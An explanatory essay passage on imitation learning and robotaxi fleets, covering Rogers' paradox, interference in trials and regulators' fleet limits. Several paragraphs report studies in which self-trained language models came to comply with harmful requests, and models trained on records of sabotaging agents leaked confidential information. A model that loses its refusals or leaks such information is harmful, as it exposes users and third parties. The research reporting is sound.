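*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) reports a related kind of forgetting in simulated robots. The robots learned from recorded demonstrations, then improved through practice without the recordings. In one design, a network proposes actions like those in the demonstrations and a second network picks the most promising. When the first network kept learning to copy the robot's own recent actions, it lost options that the robot had not used lately. After a million steps of practice, success rates were 40% on one task and 19% on another. When the researchers froze the first network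 at the start of practice, the rates were 85% and 71%. Robots trained on recordings of six human operators showed the same pattern.

Freezing worked only for networks that could represent several ways of acting in the same situation. Performance still collapsed in a simpler network that merged them into one. Each robot also learned only from itself, so the study shows the forgetting but not how it would spread through a population.

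Language models have their own rare and important behaviour, which is refusing dangerous requests. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate the answers they would give with some harmless extra feedback. At first the models refused or safely answered every harmful request in the training set. After many rounds, one model complied with up to 64% of the harmful requests in a separate test, up from 31% before, even though the simulated user giving the feedback had praised its refusals.

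Sampling cannot explain this, since the training data were full of refusals. The cause is still unclear. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have the effect, so it is not an inevitable result of self-training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports that a model became less safe after training itself, and doubts that bad examples were responsible. Keeping rare behaviour in the data may therefore be necessary but not sufficient to preserve it.

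### Rogers' paradox

Even if the copying is perfect and nothing drops out of the data, the right behaviour can change, for instance when a city redesigns its junctions. The anthropologist Alan Rogers analysed this problem in 1988 to find out what animals and people gain by copying one another. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, rebuilds his model.

In each generation, the right behaviour changes with probability 0.1, which makes all earlier behaviour wrong. Individual learners study the world for themselves and, in this example, are always right. Imitators copy a random member of the previous generation. If imitators make up a share p of the population and a fraction a of them are right, then

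a = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pa], which gives a = 0.9(1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p).

| Share of imitators | Imitators who are right | Whole population that is right |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 82% | 91% |
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 99% | 8% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A lone imitator behaves correctly 90% of the time without observing the world, because everyone it might copy has observed it. When imitators make up 99% of the population, only one member in a hundred behaves correctly just after the right behaviour changes. Correct behaviour then spreads so slowly that only about 10% have it ten generations later, which is the average time between changes.

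Learning for oneself usually takes more effort than copying. If being right is worth 1 point and the effort of learning takes away 0.2, individual learners always end up with 0.8. Imitators get 0.9 while they are rare, so others start copying too. Copying becomes less rewarding as it spreads, until imitators make up about 56% of the population and also get 0.8. Copying spreads because it benefits the copier, but everyone ends up with exactly what they would have had if nobody had ever copied. This result is called Rogers' paradox.

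The result is worse for anyone affected by other people's mistakes, because the population used to be right all the time and is now right 89% of the time. The effort that members save compensates them for this loss of accuracy, but it doesn't help a pedestrian they fail to notice.

The share of clones in a fleet could also rise above 56%. Rogers' balance depends on members giving up imitation when it no longer benefits them, whereas the share of clones depends on what companies sell and passengers buy. The balance can fail even among animals. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland simulated populations whose members copy their neighbours, and found that copying can spread even while it pushes average success below that of individual learners.

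The best-known solution is to copy selectively. A critical learner copies first, checks whether the copied behaviour works, and studies the world only if it doesn't. If everyone does this and the checks are perfect and use up no points, everyone is always right and loses points to learning in only one generation in ten, for an average of 0.98 points instead of 0.8. In the tutorial's simulation, where individual learning often fails, critical learners still take over almost the whole population. Rendell and colleagues found some conditions in which plain copying does better than critical learning.

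The checks do not have to be perfect. If critical learners notice a fraction d of their errors and correct those, the share of the population that is right is

d / (0.1 + 0.9d).

With d at 0.5, that is 91%, the same as if half the population were individual learners. With d at 0.1, it is 53%. So a population made up entirely of imitators can keep up with a changing world, as long as its members often find out when they are wrong.

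### People and AI systems that learn from each other

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to Rogers' model. The simulation has 1,000 people, and the right behaviour changes in 1% of time steps. Individual learning succeeds about 63% of the time after the model applies a penalty for using it. People whose behaviour is right are slightly more likely to survive each step, and newcomers inherit the survivors' ways of learning. Consulting the AI system carries no penalty. After each step the system learns from everyone at once, so its accuracy matches the population's average.

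The paradox appeared again, as the population's long-run accuracy score was 0.58 with or without the AI system. Making the AI system easier or more reliable to learn from than other people did not change this score. Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| People lose access to the AI whenever learning alone would work better on average | None, though people rely on the AI much less |
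| People check the AI's answer and learn for themselves if it is wrong | Higher, but less so when the world changes fast |
| The AI updates less often | Little at first, then lower, especially when the world changes fast |
| The AI also learns directly from the world | Much higher if this is cheap and reliable; lower if it is often wrong and people do not check |

In the first two rows, a rule about when to consult the AI helped individuals but not the population, whereas checking each answer helped everyone. This difference matters for policy, but the simulated people always recognise a wrong answer, and Collins and colleagues cite research in which real people believed wrong answers from AI.

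In another version, each use of the AI made a person 10% worse at learning alone, so seven uses reduced that ability by more than half. Accuracy then fell below the level that checking had achieved without this loss of skill. If people could also learn from other people, at a higher cost but without losing skill, they increasingly did so and accuracy stayed high. That shift happens easily in a simulation where newcomers resemble survivors, but real people would have to notice that they were losing a skill they seldom used.

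### A machine's strategy among people

The simulation assumes that people adopt what machines do. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,155 participants. Players made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost them money. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards, which people rarely think of.

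The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had trained on the task. Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and then left a demonstration for the next generation. They did not know which players were machines.

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine to copy. The strategy survived to the last generation in 9 of these 15 populations, long after the machines were gone. Many of the players who used it could explain it in words.

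This is much better evidence of people copying machines than any evidence from the road, but the conditions were favourable because players could see who scored well, and a high score meant a better strategy. In the researchers' simulation, the machines' benefit disappeared when learners copied a random predecessor instead of a successful one.

Copying successful people can also spread behaviour that harms others. The experiment could not show this, because no player's choices hurt anyone else. A driver who pushes into short gaps arrives sooner but forces other drivers to brake. If people copied the cars that arrived first, a clone's habit of pushing in would spread for the same reason that the good strategy did.

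### Whether developers' methods break the loop

The obvious remedy is to filter clones out of the training data, but a driving company that knows which cars are its own may not recognise other companies' clones. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies for text assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has reliable labels.

Deleting only the bad behaviour is even riskier. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained language models on synthetic records of software agents, some of which sabotaged other agents. The trained models leaked confidential information in 24.9% of tests, up from 4.6% before training, and the increase remained after Dixit removed every hostile action from the records. Xie and Hu describe experiments in which a model passed on a preference through unrelated data, but only to models built from the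 same starting point. Successive versions of one company's clone usually share a starting point.

Fresh human data would help more. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that adding new real data in every round prevents collapse. But as clones replace people, there are fewer people left to record, and those who remain have adapted to the clones.

Old recordings are plentiful. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already hold large stores of human text from before synthetic data became common. These recordings preserve rare behaviour, but also behaviour that has since become wrong. The theory of model collapse doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that the truth never changes. If the rules at a junction change after nine years, nine-tenths of a ten-year archive shows drivers following the old ones. Giving more weight to the archive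 helps the clone retain the emergency swerve but makes it slower to learn the new rules.

Feedback from outcomes can resolve that conflict, because it tests behaviour against the world as it is now. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which a strong labeller supplies a verified answer to each synthetic question before the next model trains on it. Driving companies already use reinforcement learning alongside imitation, which makes their cars something like critical learners. But reinforcement learning in a simulator tests the car against the simulator, which can be as out of date as any recording.

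Outcomes also provide little training signal about very rare events. A car that has lost the ability to swerve gets no bad result to learn from until it needs to swerve, and a car that makes others brake may never get one. In the earlier formula, d could be close to 1 for ordinary driving and close to 0 for the cases that matter most.

Rogers' imitators copy whomever they happen to meet, whereas one software update can reach a whole fleet of cars. If the company could tell which of its cars had responded correctly, such updates could make the fleet right nearly as often as a lone imitator, even if 99% of the cars only ever copied.

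## Testing and designing for a higher share of copies

An ordinary trial gives a new treatment to some people, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. This works for a headache pill because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache. But cars share a road, so a new driving policy in one car changes the journeys of the cars around it. Statisticians call it interference when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome.

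Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, explain that the result of a small trial carries over to a whole population only if there is no interference. In one of their examples, a student grant raises college enrolment in a small trial. If every school-leaver received the grant, graduates would become more common and their wage advantage would shrink, so fewer people would enrol than the trial predicted. They cite earlier work in which ignoring this effect made the estimate wrong by a factor of about ten.

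### A saving that disappears as it spreads

Suppose a trip across a city takes 30 minutes, and a company sells a driving policy that makes a car squeeze into every gap. A car with the policy arrives 3 minutes sooner than cars without it, but it makes other cars brake. Each additional 10 percentage points of traffic using the policy adds 1 minute to everyone's trip.

| Share of cars with the policy | Trip with it (minutes) | Trip without it | Saving a trial would report | Average trip |
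|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | – | 30 |
| 5% | 27.5 | 30.5 | 3 | 30.35 |
| 30% | 30 | 33 | 3 | 32.1 |
| 80% | 35 | 38 | 3 | 35.6 |

At 5%, users gain only 2.5 minutes compared with the old 30. The other half minute of the reported saving comes from harm to the comparison group. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) point out in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* that in the extreme case a policy could look successful just by making the untreated group worse off.

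At 80%, everyone is slower than before the policy existed, including its users. A trial at that share would still show the policy saving 3 minutes, and no user would want to switch it off, because their trip would take 3 minutes longer.

### Varying the share on purpose

Researchers can see the damage only by comparing whole populations with different shares of clones. Simulation is the cheapest way to do this. Engineers fix a share, choose at random which simulated drivers are clones, and run the traffic long enough for jams to build up. They record the results separately for clones, people and everyone together, then repeat the run at other shares up to 100%.

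The main weakness of these simulations is that the simulated people respond however the engineers programmed them to. Engineers can partly address this by repeating the whole series with different assumptions about how people respond. If the conclusion holds under all of them, it matters less which one is right. If it doesn't, the engineers know which human response to measure first.

On real roads, researchers can randomly assign each area a share of copies, then randomly choose which individuals in that area to treat. Comparing untreated people in areas with different shares reveals the interference. The sample is much smaller, though, because each area counts roughly as one observation. In Wager and Xu's example, a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country.

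A company with only one city can randomly assign weeks instead, putting 200 cars on the road in some weeks and 1,000 in others. This would detect effects that quickly rise and fall with the number of cars, such as queues for remote help. It would miss slow changes in people's habits, which carry over from one week to the next.

### Job seekers in 235 French towns

Crépon and colleagues ran one of the clearest trials of this kind, on a programme in which private agencies coached unemployed graduates under 30. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which individuals in each area would receive the offer.

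The table shows the differences after eight months, in percentage points, among the 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start.

| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of over six months | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the programme, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered it, against people in areas without the programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Offered it, against people in areas without the programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

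An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. The second row suggests that much of the gain came from coached graduates taking jobs that graduates without a coach would otherwise have got. The estimated loss to graduates without a coach is uncertain, since the 2.1 points are significant only at the 10% level and the 1.3 points are not significant. The loss was larger in weak labour markets.

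Only 43% of the unemployed graduates who were offered the programme took it up. Crépon and colleagues estimate that, for every 1,000 who did, the programme helped 36 find a stable job but kept 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated graduates around them from finding one. Comparing treated and untreated graduates within the same areas would have put the gain at 57 jobs. The researchers caution against reading the figures as a net loss, because the margin of error includes zero, but they could not rule out that the programme created no jobs at all.

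The trial did not show that displacement grew with the share of eligible graduates offered a coach, although theory predicts it. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising that share from 25% to 75% increased the proportion of all young job seekers with an offer by 9.5 points, and the proportion with a coach by only about 4. Most of the trial's findings came from the areas with no programme. A trial of clones would need such areas too, and the clones' actual share of traffic would have to differ between areas as much as their assigned share.

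### The effect of a small increase

A company that is about to expand needs to know what a slightly higher share would do. *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) expresses this as a derivative:

marginal effect = d/dp of the expected average outcome.

In the city with the gap-squeezing policy, the policy adds 10 minutes per unit of share to everybody's trip and saves its user 3 minutes. The average trip therefore takes 30 + 7p minutes, and the marginal effect is 7. One more percentage point of adoption adds about 4 seconds to the average trip. Measuring the marginal effect reveals the harm even at a share of 5%, where the ordinary trial shows only a benefit.

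*Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) proposes a way to measure the effect of a higher share of copies: pair similar large areas and give the two areas in each pair slightly different shares. The comparison includes interference without a model of how it works, but the differences can be tiny. Between two cities with shares of 10% and 12%, the average trip would differ by about 8 seconds, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

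Wager and Xu use individuals instead of areas, and fill the gap with a model. Take their example of a road toll, with invented numbers:

1. Charge each driver slightly more or slightly less than the standard toll, at random. The average toll stays the same, so congestion hardly changes.
2. Compare the drivers. Suppose that, at today's congestion, trips fall by 10% for each extra euro.
3. Correct for what would happen if everyone paid more. The roads would clear a little and tempt some drivers back. If a traffic model predicts that each 1% fall in traffic brings back 0.5%, the total fall x satisfies x = 10 − 0.5x, which gives about 6.7%.
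4. Move the toll a small step in the better direction and repeat.

A car either runs the cloned policy or doesn't, but engineers can adjust its settings by small amounts. For example, they could lengthen or shorten each car's headway, observe how the driver behind responds, and use a traffic model to predict the effect of changing the whole fleet.

The method requires that people affect one another only through a few totals, such as overall congestion, so it is less suited to a disturbance that passes from one car to the next. A marginal effect also applies only near the share of clones at which it is measured. In the earlier queue-jumping example where everyone gains 1 point from cheating, nobody cheats until clones reach half the population, so the marginal effect at 40% is zero.

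### Petrol stations that both adopt

Some effects appear only when neighbours adopt the same kind of system. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found one such effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

Stations do not announce that they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in a shorter article with the same main title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). The researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its price and how fast it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations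 met that test. To separate the software's effect from other differences between stations, they used how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In small markets where all stations had adopted, margins were up by almost 40% relative to markets where none had. After everyone adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, which leaves little to gain from cutting prices.

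An early trial would have missed this. If 5% of stations adopt independently, both stations adopt in only one of every 400 two-station markets.

Pricing algorithms pursue profit and learn from results rather than imitating people, and the researchers could not see whether competing stations used the same program. The study is still useful field evidence that an effect can be absent when one station adopts an algorithm alone and large when direct competitors all adopt.

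For cars, the junction is the equivalent of the local market. If clones make up 10% of a city's traffic and cars mix at random, four cars that meet at a junction will all be clones one time in 10,000. At 80%, they will all be clones 41% of the time. All four could also be clones outside a stadium when one company's customers leave at once, even if the citywide share is still tiny.

### Limiting the share

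The simplest protection is to expand in stages and measure at each one before continuing. A useful limit would apply to a district at a given hour, because a limit on a company's total fleet would not prevent the stadium problem. Each stage would have to last long enough for people to change their habits.

The case for stages is supported more by reasoning than by evidence, and the delay can cause harm. Waymo estimates that its early-2026 fleet prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days. If additional cars were as safe, a limit that kept that fleet from doubling for a year would mean about 45 more serious-injury crashes.

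### Variety among the cars

Another protection is to have several companies build their policies independently. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops all its cars. If it runs every car in the city, the city has a 1% chance of losing them all. If four such companies each run a quarter of the cars and their faults are independent, the city has about a 4% chance of losing at least a quarter of its cars, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of losing all of them in the same year.

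The benefit is smaller failures, since the average number of stopped cars is the same. This benefit depends on the companies' failures being independent. If a tenth of each company's risk comes from something all four rely on, such as a mobile network, the chance of losing every car returns to about 1 in 1,000. The commercial AI systems described earlier often made the same mistakes even though different companies built them. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. Cities could do the same for the maps, networks and base models that robotaxis share.

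More suppliers also means more testing, because each system has to work with all the others. Four systems form six pairs to test, and ten form 45. Each company then has fewer recordings to train its system on.

Cars from a single company can differ too, if each samples from the range of human behaviour. This sampling kept clones from waiting forever at the one-lane bridge. But the full range includes reckless drivers, so engineers should limit the variation to choices that have several safe answers. Cars can take different detours, or wait for different lengths of time at a junction where nobody has priority, but they should all stop at a red light.

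Random variation makes a policy harder to certify, because evaluators have to check a range of behaviour. A company might also struggle to explain in court why one of its cars randomly selected the action that led to a crash. Variation also doesn't help when a car faces a problem that no version of the policy can solve.

### Practice against copies

Of these measures, training clones against one another has the best experimental support, though all of it comes from simulation. Human-regularised self-play, described earlier, made collisions among copies rare and took little computing power.

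Copies can develop habits that work only among themselves. Developers could reduce this risk by drawing a new share of copies for every training scene, so that the policy is trained at 5%, 50% and 100%. A population-aware policy could then adjust to the mix it observes, but it would still be prepared only for the simulated people it encountered in training.

### Enough help when many cars stop at once

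Testing will not find every shared fault, so a fleet also needs a fallback that works when many cars fail together, as they did in the blackout of December 2025. In the earlier example, a fleet's usual 10 requests in ten minutes rose to 200 during a power cut. If a remote worker needs three minutes to help a car, three people can handle the usual load. To clear the 200 within ten minutes, the company needs

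200 × 3 / 10 = 60 people.

Paying 57 people to stand by all year is expensive. Companies could share a reserve team, but a blackout would hit all of them at once. It would be better if cars could pull out of the way without help. Staff would then have to help only the cars that can't, and a stopped car would do less harm while it waits. A company can test any of these arrangements by having several hundred cars request help in the same minute.

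### What regulators require

Several regulators now control the number of cars, but their published conditions barely cover how the cars behave together. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026 that let the department restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. Before then, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from the robotaxi company Cruise blocked emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

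The new power applies only after a problem has arisen. To move from one permit stage to the next, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with ordinary-sized vehicles and describe its evidence that they are safe. A company could meet the mileage requirement with cars that never encounter one another, and the department's summary mentions no test of many cars together.

The rules do address some joint failures. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds, whereas one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout. Officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. But every car would carry out that order at once, so the cars could get in each other's way at the exits.

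Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised, and whether several of their cars were immobilised at the same time. This is the closest the rules come to measuring shared failure, but a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Only about 60 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have counted, because in the rest the cars eventually drove on by themselves. The department will receive operating data monthly or quarterly, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, and can ask for details of particular incidents.

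Nevada limits fleet sizes in advance. In August 2026 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 driverless cars in the county that includes Las Vegas during its first 12 months, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each. A day before the commissioners met, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (Popa, 2026) had reported a much smaller allowance. The conditions the authority announced cover inspections, insurance, crash reports and a 24-hour emergency contact. None of them makes growth towards the limit depend on how the first few hundred cars affect traffic.

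London is moving more slowly. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) reports that the city's transport authority approved up to 15 supervised cars for a one-year trial. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the Transport Committee has since recommended that the authority be able to set fleet limits under national rules planned for 2027. A trial of 15 cars can reveal individual mistakes, but it is far too small to show what would happen if such cars made up a large share of traffic.

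### What a trial at a low share cannot show

None of these methods can show how people will behave after years at a high share of copies. Trials at a low share don't observe that behaviour, and simulations reproduce whatever response their builders assumed. Two cities could look identical until clones reach 20% of traffic and then develop in opposite directions, and data from below 20% would not tell them apart. Results can also depend on when they are measured. In the French trial, the programme's benefit was visible after eight months but had disappeared after twelve.

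The objection applies to some questions more than others. Engineers can test how clones behave towards one another without forecasting what people will do, by using a closed track where every car is a clone. They can also observe how people first react to a high share of clones, by putting volunteers in a driving simulator where 80% of the other cars are clones. They still don't know how people's habits, skills and expectations will change over years.

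A small town could provide some of that evidence if clones replaced most of its drivers long before they did so elsewhere. But its residents would still meet ordinary traffic whenever they left town, and a single town would provide only one observation.

### Monitoring a growing fleet

Monitoring during expansion can catch problems that grow steadily and show up in everyday data. Companies can track how many cars ask for help in the same minute, how close the queue comes to the most that staff can handle, and how strongly their cars amplify braking. Cities can track journey times, delays to ambulances, and the gaps people leave in front of automated cars. They need to start early, because once most drivers are clones, nobody can record how people used to drive. Keeping some comparable cities at a low share also helps separate the effect of clones from other changes.

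Monitoring would catch other problems too late. A problem that appears only once the share of copies crosses a threshold gives no earlier warning. Problems that appear only in rare emergencies can also go unnoticed, because a fleet might double several times between one citywide blackout and the next. The first evidence that the larger fleet can't cope would then be its failure during a blackout.

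Even a visible problem takes time to recognise. In the city with the gap-squeezing policy, users stop saving time when the share reaches 30%. Suppose the city needs a year to establish this. If the share grows by 5 percentage points a year, it will be 35% by then, and users' trips will take half a minute longer than before the policy existed. If the share doubles every year, it will be 60%, and their trips will take 3 minutes longer.
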